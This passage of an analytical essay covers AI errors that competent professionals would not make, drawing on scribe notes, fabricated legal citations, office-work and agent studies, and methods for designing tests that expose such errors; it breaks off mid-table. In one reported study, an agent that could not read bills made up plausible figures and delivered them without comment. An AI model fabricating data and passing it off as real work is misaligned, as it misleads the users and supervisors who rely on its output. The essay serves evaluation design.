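
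An ordinary licensing question wouldn't have revealed the weakness, because one of its options is always right. But a hospital's software may offer a fixed list of diagnoses, and a patient's illness may not be on it.

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, coped best. That suggests the weakness may fade as such models become standard, but later evidence is mixed. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Cystoscopic Image Interpretation and Bladder Lesion Classification* (2026) tested whether models would choose "none of the above" for bladder images that fitted no listed category. Depending on the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o did so for only 9.5% to 27.3% of those images, although Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model. OpenAI's o3 did so for 45.5%, and for 63.6% after seeing worked examples. The percentages suggest there were only about 22 such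 images, so the differences between models are uncertain.

Japan's medical licensing exam includes answers that are dangerous as well as wrong. These options are contraindicated, meaning they could harm the patient. *The Advanced Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Detecting Contraindicated Options* found that OpenAI's o1 handled them better than the older GPT-4, but the test had only 15 questions, and the models' results differed on just two.

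### Consultation notes that change the decision

Exam questions also come with the facts already settled, whereas patients are often unsure of them. In a conference talk, *Inside 847 Production Clinical AI Notes*, Fox (2026) describes the errors this uncertainty can cause in medical notes written by ambient scribes, which are programs that listen to consultations. Sebastian Fox is a doctor whose company builds systems for evaluating AI, so he has a commercial interest in such errors. His examples come from three scribes that he considers among the best on the market.

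In one consultation, a doctor asks whether a headache came on suddenly or gradually, and the patient says she doesn't know, it just happened. The AI scribe records a sudden onset, which is a warning sign of bleeding in the brain and can change which tests the patient gets. In another consultation, a doctor proposes tests, the patient asks to try antibiotics first, and they agree to put the tests off. The note says to arrange the tests that day. Both notes use words spoken in the consultation, but they misstate the patient's answer or the agreed plan.

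In Fox's opening example, a patient over 50 has a new headache, and her jaw aches when she chews. Together these symptoms suggest giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can destroy sight within days. The scribe omits the jaw pain, and the note describes a tension headache to treat with paracetamol.

A tired doctor writing up notes after a long clinic could make any of these errors, so they aren't clearly non-human. An AI scribe might also mistake "Humalog" for "Humulin", an insulin that acts at a different speed, but a human typist could mishear it too. Another case does seem non-human. A man in his twenties saw his doctor about tonsillitis, and the AI-written note wrongly listed chest pain, suspected angina and diabetes drugs, along with a hospital address that did not exist. Weeks later, he was invited to eye screening for diabetics. A doctor might accidentally paste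 in another patient's history, but would be unlikely to make up a hospital address.

Fox says that language models mostly don't make stupid mistakes any more, and he worries more about errors that look ordinary. He cites a large study of notes written by AI scribes, which he doesn't name. About one note in 20 had an error that could seriously harm the patient, nearly one in five left out something important, and more than one in ten contained something invented. We can't say whether the scribes are worse than doctors without the same figures for notes that doctors write themselves.

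Fox also built an automated checker that compared each note with the transcript, following detailed instructions. It passed most notes, but one in five of those had a serious error. That is four times the rate in the study he cites, even though the checker had already removed the notes it found fault with. He must have used harder consultations or counted more kinds of error as serious. The result still gives hospitals a reason not to rely on a second model to check the first.

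A licensing exam would miss nearly all of these errors because its questions already establish what the patient said and which details matter. A model that sees "jaw pain on chewing" in a question has a good chance of naming the disease, but the scribe has to decide that the jaw pain belongs in the note.

### Invented court cases

Lawyers' use of AI has produced the best-documented error no competent human professional would make, which is citing cases that don't exist. In June 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has since built a database of court decisions that deal with invented material. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that it held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, roughly 90% of them written that year.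 By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves rather than professionals, but Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The database also does not prove in every case that AI was responsible. For example, Charlotin lists the AI tool in one British immigration case as "implied".

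The total is tiny compared with the number of lawsuits. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), from a company that sells software to law firms, counts about 955 documented cases of AI hallucination among some 40 million lawsuits filed in the United States since January 2023, or one in 42,000. But many of those lawsuits involved no AI, and judges don't catch every invention, so this ratio is a poor measure of how often a model invents a case when asked for one. Even specialised legal research tools, which look up real documents before answering, gave false information 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). People who got into trouble had mostly used ordinary chatbots, according to Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

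Newer models appear to invent fewer citations. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases of invented citations for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. He logged 117 for the first 54 days of the fourth, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and doesn't consider invented citations a major problem.

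Part of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. Based on the quarterly figures, the database now holds about 944 cases from before 2026, over 200 more than Bloomberg Law's count at the end of 2025. Similar late additions would raise the counts for recent quarters too, but they are unlikely to double the latest one.

Courts have responded mainly by punishing the lawyers. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, complained that the problem "shows no sign of abating" and fined the lawyer $2,500 for invented citations in a brief and evasive answers about them (Coale, 2026, *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*). A federal judge in New York imposed a heavier penalty, ending a case over a lawyer's false citations and then ordering the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers, who had uncovered them (Law360,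 *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). New York's state judges have been more lenient with people who have no lawyer (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers*). The law library at the University of North Carolina also describes a change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

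These penalties are for the human error of filing the brief without checking it. A Delaware case shows how ordinary that error can be. A judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but fined only two of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* explains that the third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

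As outright fabrications become rarer, other kinds of mistake make up a larger share of errors. Hicks summarises tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models, when writing briefs, sometimes conceded points that the client could have contested, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that no longer stood. In the table below, the first and last columns follow Hicks, and the middle one applies the definition.

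| Error in a brief | Would a competent lawyer make it by accident? | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Practically never | A free database search |
| The case is real but doesn't support the point | Sometimes | Reading the case |
| Another court has overturned the decision | Sometimes | A citator, a service that tracks whether a decision still stands |
| A concession or a dropped argument hurts the client | Yes | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

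Citing a case that doesn't exist is the strangest error but also the easiest to catch, because anyone can check in a minute whether a case exists. A needless concession is harder to catch because it looks like ordinary legal writing, and only a good lawyer with time to spare will spot it. Existing safeguards catch some of the errors that look human. For example, publishers have sold citators for decades because lawyers have always risked citing overturned decisions.

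The bar exam would not have exposed the invented cases. The New York State Bar Association notes that the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use, doesn't test the law of any particular place. There is therefore little reason for candidates to cite real decisions or for examiners to look them up.

### Office work that experts judged unfit to use

Most office jobs have no licensing exam, so researchers have to compare the work itself. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, did so for 44 occupations, including law, nursing and accountancy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience set tasks from their own jobs and supplied the finished product, such as a report or spreadsheet. Other experts in the same occupation then compared human and AI versions of 220 tasks without being told which was which. They rated the work of the best model, Claude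 Opus 4.1, as good as the human version or better 47.6% of the time. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons.

An average of wins and losses doesn't measure how bad the losses are, so the researchers asked more experts to grade GPT-5's work on the tasks it had lost. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", for errors such as insulting a customer, giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. About 26% were "bad", meaning unfit for use but not dangerous. In 23% of cases, the second expert disagreed with the first and preferred GPT-5's version. In the remaining losses, nearly half of the total, GPT-5's work was acceptable but the person's was better.

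GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so the catastrophic failures among those losses amount to less than 2% of all its work, and the unfit results, including the catastrophic ones, to about 18%. Two per cent is a lot for a firm that handles thousands of such tasks a month. But human professionals also make wrong diagnoses, and nobody graded their losing work in the same way, so we don't know how much of it was unfit.

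A less serious failure in the same experiment fits the definition much better. More than half of the PDF files GPT-5 produced had black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had what the researchers call egregious formatting errors. A professional would notice these errors on opening the file. GPT-5 looked at images of its finished pages in only 15% of cases.

The researchers then told GPT-5 in the prompt to convert every page to an image and inspect it. The share of cases in which it looked at its pages rose to 97%, and the black squares disappeared. The PowerPoint errors fell only to 64%, so looking at a page was not always enough to get it right. No professional exam would have exposed either fault, because examiners assume that candidates can see their own work. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and the black squares were evidently easy to fix even then.

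### The same jobs done by people and agents

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded how the work was done as well as the results. They hired 48 freelancers with relevant experience, three for each of 16 tasks such as analysing data, checking attendance records or designing a logo. Four agent set-ups attempted the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4.

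At a high level, people and agents worked alike, with 83% of their steps in common. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's. On tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time. The two OpenHands versions cost an average of $0.94 and $2.39 per task, compared with $24.79 for a person.

One simple bookkeeping task was to copy figures from photographed bills into a spreadsheet. An agent that couldn't read the bills made up plausible numbers, put them in an Excel file and delivered it without comment. When Wang and colleagues used a language model to summarise the agent's recorded actions, the summary wrongly described a script to extract data from the bills, as the user had asked, so a supervisor who skimmed it would have approved the work.

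A bookkeeper who couldn't read a bill would ask for a better copy. Some bookkeepers do invent figures, but that is fraud, so the agent's error looks unlike a human one. Wang and colleagues give it as an example but don't say how often it happened. An accounting exam would not have caught the error, because the figures in exam questions are already typed out. In a later attempt, the researchers gave the agent a description of how a person had done the task, opening the bills one at a time and combining the results at the end. The agent then produced the correct spreadsheet.

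In another task, a user supplied companies' annual reports as PDF files. The agent had trouble extracting the numbers, so it searched the web for the reports and used whatever it found. This is closer to what people do, since a junior analyst might well download a cleaner copy. But the analyst would probably mention it, and would know that a private company's accounts can't be found that way.

The agents in the study date from 2025, and newer ones should have less trouble with unreadable bills. The people in the study used AI tools in about a quarter of their recorded sessions.

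### Problems that nobody points out

Candidates can usually tell from an exam question what kind of problem they have. On a tax exam, they know the answer involves tax. At work, noticing the problem is often the hard part. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests whether models notice it, using 223 tasks. Each task is a request for something routine, such as a memo or an email, accompanied by documents in which a careful reader would find a reason to do something else.

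In one task, a company pays its developers for every bug they find. The number of bugs found rises by 316%, and the records show that in 67% of cases the developer who found the bug had also written the faulty code. Every model praised the scheme's success, and none pointed out that it was paying people to create bugs. In another task, a sales executive who has beaten the target by 14% every quarter submits 50 pages of gloomy market analysis and asks for the target to stay flat. No model asked why an executive with that sales record would make this request.

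Each task has about five mandatory criteria, many of which check that the response avoided a predicted mistake. A response that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 16 models, passed 27.9% of the tasks it completed. GPT-5.4 passed 21.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 15.7%. These figures come from each model's best of three attempts, so typical performance would be slightly lower.

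The models' failures overlapped heavily. If the failures had been independent, we would expect about 27 tasks to have gone unsolved by all of the 12 strongest models, but 107 went unsolved by all 16 models. Still, the models often succeeded on different tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 61 and GPT-5.4 passed 47, with only 26 in common.

It is much less clear that competent professionals would do better, because no people attempted the tasks. Experienced practitioners reviewed the scenarios, but they were only asked whether the tasks were realistic and hard enough for a senior person. Maloo describes the errors as ones that "a senior practitioner would correct on a junior's first draft". If so, junior staff make them regularly, and an employer who compares AI with juniors would have to call them human errors.

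The scoring is also severe, because a model must meet every criterion to pass a task. A model that met each of five criteria 77% of the time, independently, would pass only about 27% of tasks, and many good managers might do no better. In one task, the model must write an improvement plan for a brilliant but destructive engineer who once sued a former employer. To pass, the plan must not set goals that depend on colleagues' cooperation or rely on colleagues' feedback, since the engineer could blame either on others in court. Every leading model scored zero. An employment lawyer would probably see the danger, but plenty of competent engineering managers would write the same friendly plan the models did.

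Maloo also reports that the models could explain the relevant ideas, such as perverse incentives, when asked directly. If so, these failures would be similar to the potemkins of Mancoridis and colleagues, in which a model defines a concept correctly and then can't use it. But KWBench doesn't repeat the tasks with a hint about what to look for, so we can't tell whether the models overlooked the problem or would have failed to solve it anyway.

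A busy manager would have trouble telling the failed responses from the successful ones. On the 158 tasks where Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero, its responses still met about 60% of the secondary criteria, which reward qualities like thoroughness and good use of the data.

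## How to find test questions that expose non-human errors

Experts who write an exam from experience draw on the mistakes they have seen people make. A senior pharmacist can list drugs with confusingly similar names, but she has never seen a colleague approve a prescription for a drug that doesn't exist, so she won't write a question about it. Experts use the same experience to write the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues compared students and chatbots on a school chemistry test. One question could trap students who think that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions. Only 56% of the students' answers were correct, compared with 87% of the chatbots' answers.

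The usual way of setting a pass mark has the same limitation. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the Angoff method, in which judges imagine a barely competent candidate and estimate that person's chance of getting each question right. The pass mark is the sum of their average estimates. Every judge would put the chance of noticing a missing X-ray at 100%, so the question would add one mark to both the pass mark and every human candidate's score. Even if an examiner kept such a question, an AI system that failed it could make up the mark on other questions.

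Testers therefore need other ways to find questions. Six methods can help, and each misses different errors.

### Mining incidents and usage logs

The most direct source of test questions is errors that AI systems have already made. Suppose an insurer logs every correction its staff make to letters written by an AI assistant, and one letter quoted page 14 of a 12-page policy. The tester first identifies the basic error, which is that the model quoted a page it did not have. A competent claims handler would notice that the page was missing, so the error is worth testing. The tester then writes a task family, which is a set of variants of one question that share the same logic and difficulty. One variant might refer to a missing schedule in a car policy, and another to a surveyor's report that nobody attached. The tester runs each variant several times on the insurer's own system, because a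 single failure may be due to chance.

For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students on a graduate AI course in October 2025 for five questions each that looked easy for people but that leading chatbots got wrong. They discarded duplicates and unsuitable questions, then tested 38 models on the remaining 235. GPT-5.5 answered 84% of the text questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 83%. Questions about pictures were harder, and no model correctly answered more than 57% of the 21 that involved counting objects.

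Logs and volunteers supply only errors that somebody noticed, so a plausible wrong figure in an insurer's letter may never reach the log. The insurer can partly correct for this by also checking a random sample of letters in full. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one letter with an error that affects one in 100, but only a 26% chance if the error affects one in 1,000.

### Making the stock answer wrong

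Language models often give the answer that fits most similar questions. A tester can exploit this by changing a fact so that the usual answer is wrong, as in the question about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. A law firm could write its own version in four steps:

1. Write down a rule of thumb that is nearly always right, such as posting a document instead of travelling with it.
2. Find a fact that overrides the rule. Here, it is that someone has to be physically present.
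3. Write a case that contains the fact but doesn't draw attention to it. A client 200 miles away wants two of the firm's staff to witness her signature on her will. Should she sign at home and post it, or travel to the office?
4. Write a twin in which the rule is right again. The client has already signed her will in front of two witnesses and wants the firm to store it.

A solicitor would tell the first client to travel, because witnesses have to see her sign, and the second to use the post.

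For *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) wrote 100 trick questions in 20 categories, based partly on failures that others had reported. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored highest of the eight models tested, at 80.3%, and GPT-4o scored 39.7%. The models averaged 40% on questions where an object has to be present, such as whether to walk or sail to a dock to get a boat repaired. Overall, they averaged 66.6% in English and 64.0% in Chinese, so the English wording is probably not the main cause of the errors. Tang did not test people on the questions.

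The car-wash study by Wu and colleagues hid impossible situations in calculation questions, such as someone fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Models avoided fewer of these traps when the question contained more irrelevant numbers. Some models recognised the impossibility but complied anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44% of the questions and avoided the trap on only 27%. When Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact on its own, more than 90% of the answers were correct. A test of the fact alone would therefore have missed most of these failures.

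Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, show why the twin is needed. A model that recommends driving everywhere will get the car-wash question right without considering where the car is. They wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differed by only a word or two, such as "couch" and "lamp", so that a practical constraint applied in one version but not in the other. If p_A is how often a model acts on the constraint when it applies, and p_R is how often it does so when the constraint is absent, then its selectivity is

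S = p_A − p_R.

A model that ignores the constraint scores 0, and so does one that always assumes it.

| | Acts on the constraint when it applies | Acts on it when it is absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first of the ten models tested on the first column alone, but fourth on selectivity. The human figures somewhat overstate how well people perform, because Li, Zhang and colleagues kept only the pairs on which raters agreed.

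The rest of the prompt can also affect whether a model answers correctly. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times in each of six set-ups. The model never answered correctly when given only the question. It was right 85% of the time when told to set out the situation, task, action and result, and 100% of the time when the prompt also included a role and details about the user. A follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the same instruction worked in all 100 runs on its own but in at most 30% of runs when embedded in a longer production prompt. The law firm should therefore test the complete system its staff will use.

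GSM-Symbolic, which Apple researchers published in 2024, was an early example of altering familiar problems. It turned school mathematics problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. One variant added a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, and this cut some models' accuracy by up to 65%. Those models are now old, but templates are still an easy way to produce new variants.

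This method finds only errors in which a system gives a familiar answer despite a fact that makes that answer wrong, and the tester has to be able to think of that fact. It would not lead a tester to check whether a system invents figures when reading a blurred bill.

### Changing something that should not matter

Software engineers often test programs whose correct output they don't know. In a metamorphic test, they change the input in a way that should leave the output unchanged or change it by a known amount, then compare the two outputs. Suppose a bookkeeping system adds up 50 invoices. The total must stay the same if the tester shuffles them, and rise by £400 if the tester adds an invoice for £400. If it doesn't, the tester has found a fault without working out the right total. Claude Opus 4.7 failed this kind of test when it responded differently to a missing "lesion" picture and a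 missing "mole" picture.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians at deciding, from a description of symptoms, whether a patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. The researchers swapped or removed the patient's gender in each case, and rewrote some cases in a more colourful or more uncertain tone. On the original cases, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians (91.7% against 90.5%), but the colourful tone cut its accuracy by ten percentage points.

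A changed tone might carry medical information, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the rewrite. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points of accuracy, and two of the open models lost 13 and 14. The physicians' accuracy barely changed, but choosing cases where their recommendation was stable nearly guaranteed that. The models' losses matter more, because they occurred where the rewrite had given physicians no reason to change their advice. All five models are now old, so the size of the losses is weak evidence about current ones.

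A metamorphic test can't detect an error that is the same in both versions. A bookkeeping system that ignores the last digit of every invoice would pass the shuffling test and the £400 test.

### Checking answers against each other

When nobody knows the right answer to a question, a tester can ask several related questions and check whether the answers could all be true. Suppose a lender's system estimates an 8% chance that a borrower will miss a payment within one year and a 6% chance within two years. Anyone who misses a payment in the first year has also missed one within two years, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

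Consistency checks can show the minimum size of a system's error. If a system gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, the errors in the two estimates add up to at least |p + q − 1|. If it gives both a 60% chance, the errors total at least 20 percentage points, though the check doesn't show how much of that belongs to each estimate.

Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed consistency checks in 2023 for tasks where people are poor judges of the answer. A chess engine gave opposite valuations to equivalent positions, and GPT-4 forecast that sports records would move both up and down over time. A model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to his record. Paleka and others later found that models that made more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, so consistency is useful evidence of accuracy when the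 outcome is still years away.

This check is still weak evidence on its own. A lending system that answered 8% to every question about missed payments would pass the check on one and two years but be useless. People also contradict themselves, especially when they answer related questions weeks apart. The lender could call a contradiction non-human only if loan officers answering the same questions under the same conditions almost never produced it.

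### Comparing people and models with equal scores

Exam boards have long had a statistical method for finding differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. *Differential Item Functioning Analysis of United States Medical Licensing Examination Step 1* uses this method to look for questions that might be unfair to some groups of medical students. A tester can apply it with people as one group and AI systems as the other.

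Suppose nurses and AI systems take the same exam, and one question requires reading a dose from a photographed chart. The tester groups the nurses and AI runs by their scores on the other questions, then compares how nurses and AI runs in the same score band did on the chart question.

| Score on other questions | Nurses right (A) | Nurses wrong (B) | AI runs right (C) | AI runs wrong (D) | Total (N) |
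|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 180 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 250 |
| High | 97 | 3 | 35 | 15 | 150 |

The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio combines the bands:

α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N).

Here α is (14.4 + 9.7) / (2.4 + 0.7), or about 7.8. A nurse's odds of getting the question right are nearly eight times those of an AI system with a similar score on the rest of the exam. An α of 1 would mean no difference, and Zeinfeld and colleagues treat an α of 2 or more as large.

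The chemistry data came from 931 students and 120 runs by six chatbots. On one question about diagrams of dissolved substances, 92% of students answered correctly, compared with 48% of the chatbot runs. Chemistry experts who reviewed the flagged questions concluded that chatbots did worse when they had to interpret diagrams or subtle wording, or do long calculations.

Zeinfeld and colleagues used two DIF methods on the chemistry test and a university entrance exam. Logistic regression flagged 20 questions across the two exams, and the Mantel–Haenszel method flagged all 20 in the opposite direction. It even labelled the diagram question as favouring chatbots. Such a complete reversal looks more like a mix-up in the labels than a real disagreement, and the raw chemistry scores support logistic regression.

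The researchers' recommended procedure also drops questions that correlate weakly with the rest of the exam, because these produced false alarms when they compared students with other students. That rule removes three questions that 92–94% of students got right, including one on which chatbots did 12 points worse. When nearly everyone answers correctly, the scores vary too little to correlate strongly with anything. A tester looking for non-human errors should keep such questions and have more people answer them.

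DIF also assumes that a single score measures ability on the whole exam. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on a safety benchmark and found 13 questions that appeared to work differently for the two companies' models. When the researchers scored three kinds of question separately, only one question still appeared to. Above all, DIF can only sort questions that someone has already written, so it can't be used to come up with new ones, such as asking nurses about a patient who isn't there.

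### Letting another model search

A language model can write and revise far more questions than a person. Wu and colleagues built most of their set this way. An accountancy firm could use the same procedure to test a system that approves travel expenses:

1. An accountant writes a few starting cases, such as a hotel receipt dated 31 June.
2. A model generates new cases of the same kind, for example a taxi ride that ended before it began.
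3. Other models check that each case is still impossible, that nobody could complete the task while ignoring the problem, and that the claim reads naturally.
4. The expenses system processes the claim, and another model judges whether it noticed the problem.
5. If the system noticed, a model rewrites the claim to hide the problem better, perhaps among exchange rates. If the system failed but the claim sounds artificial, the model makes it more natural.
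6. Claims that read naturally and cause a failure go to accountants, who decide whether a competent colleague would have caught them.

Wu and colleagues kept up to five questions from each starting case. The method's main weakness is that it rewards disguise, so the search drifts towards questions that would fool people too. Plenty of clerks would approve a receipt dated 31 June in a stack of 40. Wu and colleagues' main results include no human baseline, so some of their traps may have this problem. Models also share errors, and a model is unlikely to propose a trap that it can't recognise.

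### Bad questions and exaggerated failure rates

A wrong answer key can make a model's correct answer look like an absurd error. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned parts of 15 popular benchmarks. In one question, someone has 14 bags of cookies, but the answer key gives the number of bags as two. To find such faults with less manual checking, they had several models answer every question and inspected each one that at least one model got "wrong".

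| Benchmark | Average errors per model before cleaning | After cleaning | Share of errors due to bad questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic stories) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

The models still made genuine errors. When asked which of two events came second, several named the first more than 85% of the time. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, but the lesson about answer keys still applies. The method also misses a faulty question if every model's answer matches the key.

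Vendrow and colleagues removed questions with missing information, such as one about a curve whose equations were absent. That is right for a mathematics test, but a professional test should deliberately include some incomplete cases, such as one with a missing X-ray, where the correct answer is that something is missing.

Test questions can also confuse people. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich found that 42 of 53 models recommended walking to the car wash in a single run, and only five recommended driving, the correct answer, in all ten runs of a second test. When a polling company put the question to 10,000 people, only 71.5% chose "drive". Many of the others may have tapped a button without thinking, but a human error rate of 28.5% is far above any sensible threshold for calling an error non-human, so the most famous absurd AI error doesn't qualify under those conditions.

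Li, Zhang and colleagues got better human results with trained, paid raters and strict selection. They accepted a scenario only if at least four of five raters agreed on the answer and two other people confirmed that the paired versions differed only in the intended fact. Of 141 candidates, 100 passed. Five raters are enough to weed out confusing questions but not to establish a low error rate, because the true human error rate could be as high as 45% even if all five are right.

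Choosing questions because a model failed them exaggerates its failure rate. Suppose a model fails each of 1,000 questions at random in 5% of runs. A tester who runs each question once and keeps the failures will have about 50 questions and an apparent failure rate of 100%. In a second run, the model will fail only two or three of them. Testers should use one set of runs to choose questions and another to measure the error rate, and should report how many questions they tried in total.

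Question selection also distorts comparisons between models. The students' questions in Blind-Spots-Bench targeted the chatbots of October 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from that generation, scored 60% on the text questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 23 points higher, perhaps partly because nobody chose questions to defeat it.

Test questions can leak into training data. The car-wash question spread across social media in February 2026, and a later model may have learned to answer "drive" without learning to consider where the car is. New variants and twins help reveal this. *The Unreasonable Benchmark* (Wang, 2026) describes a crowdsourced set of easy questions that grows as people find new failures, while its maintainers retire solved questions. This keeps the set useful for finding weaknesses, but scores from different years are not comparable. An employer should also keep some solved questions, because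 an update can bring an old error back.

### A test for a pharmacy's dispensing check

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants software to check prescriptions before staff hand over the medicine. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented drug names by adding real endings to made-up stems. Models often treated "dimicillin" as a real antibiotic because of its ending, and they were more cautious when the ending was invented too. Some models specialised in medicine made this mistake most often. A pharmacist would also recognise "-cillin", but would look for the product and not find it. Mo and colleagues did not test pharmacists, so the chain would have to do that itself. It could build its test as follows.

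1. Define the task. The software receives a scanned prescription and the patient's record, and has to approve, query or reject the prescription. The error is approving something that pharmacists almost never would. The reference population is community pharmacists working at their usual pace with their usual reference books. The thresholds are 1% for pharmacists and 2% for the software.

2. List what nobody checks a pharmacist for. This includes noticing whether there is a prescription at all, whether the drug exists, whether the record belongs to the same patient and whether the date is in the future. Someone from outside the profession should help, because pharmacists no longer notice that they know these things.

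3. Write cases with several methods.
   - If the logs show that the software once approved a blank scan, add a shopping list and an appointment letter.
   - To make the stock answer wrong, prescribe "dimicillin" for a chest infection, where approving a penicillin would be routine.
   - For a metamorphic test, replace a brand name with the generic name and check that the decision stays the same. *ColdDDI* (2026) applies this idea to predictions of drug interactions. RABBITS, a dataset that *Zero-Shot ATC Coding with Large Language Models for Clinical Assessments* (2024) describes, has 3,680 expert-verified entries for testing brand and generic names. A pharmacist should approve each swap, because the brand matters for some epilepsy drugs.
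   - For a consistency check, ask whether warfarin interacts with aspirin and, in a separate run, whether aspirin interacts with warfarin.
   - Have another model add realistic clutter, such as delivery notes, to cases that the software failed.

4. Give each trap a twin that the software should approve, such as the same prescription for amoxicillin. Otherwise, software that queries everything would get a perfect score.

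5. Have pharmacists take the test. Mix the traps with ordinary prescriptions, perhaps one in 20, so that nobody is expecting them. If 60 pharmacists each answer five variants from a task family without an error, the 300 answers suggest an error rate below about 1%. This is slightly optimistic, because answers from the same person are not fully independent. A DIF analysis of the whole test can then point to other cases on which the software does worse than pharmacists with similar scores. Cases that pharmacists often miss belong in a separate test of ordinary errors.

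6. Write a separate answer key for each twin. Li, Zhang and colleagues gave a model that graded answers the same notes for both versions of a question, and it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in the version without the constraint. The key should also accept different names for the same drug, as the one in *RxScribe Bench* (2026) does.

7. Run the complete software, with its real prompt and databases, and discard the runs that helped to choose the cases.

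8. Keep at least half of the cases secret, and write new variants for every major update.

Suppose the software then approves nonexistent drugs in 14 of 200 runs, while the pharmacists never do in 300 answers. The software's true error rate on these cases is probably between 4% and 11%, so the error is non-human. The chain could prevent it by having the software look up every name in a drug database before approving anything. If the software also confuses two real drugs with similar names in 3% of cases, and pharmacists do so in 2%, that error is human, and the pharmacy's existing second check may already catch it.

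## How to score the test: repeated runs, severity and rare failures

A percentage of correct answers is a poor summary of a test like the pharmacy's. Software that scores 90% might fail the same cases on every run or different ones each time, and its errors might cause a delay or a death. The percentage also can't show whether the software makes an error that occurs once in 10,000 prescriptions.

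### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Developers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs is correct. It suits tasks like programming, where a user can generate several answers and keep the one that works. A pharmacy can't do that, because its staff don't know in advance which of the software's decisions is right. It needs pass^k, the chance that all k runs are correct. If a system answers a question correctly with probability p and its runs are independent,

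pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

Two systems that are both right 90% of the time can differ greatly on these measures.

| System | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same 10% of questions | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Fails every question 10% of the time | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |

Running the software twice and comparing the answers would expose most of the second system's errors and none of the first's.

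A tester never knows p, so they have to estimate these scores from n runs, of which c were correct. The standard method looks at every possible set of k runs and counts the share in which all are correct, or at least one is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Take a question with five correct runs out of six. Its pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four runs from the six, and only five of them leave out the wrong run, so pass^4 is 5/15, or one third. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but with so few runs that shortcut gives too high a figure on average.

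| Correct runs out of six | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
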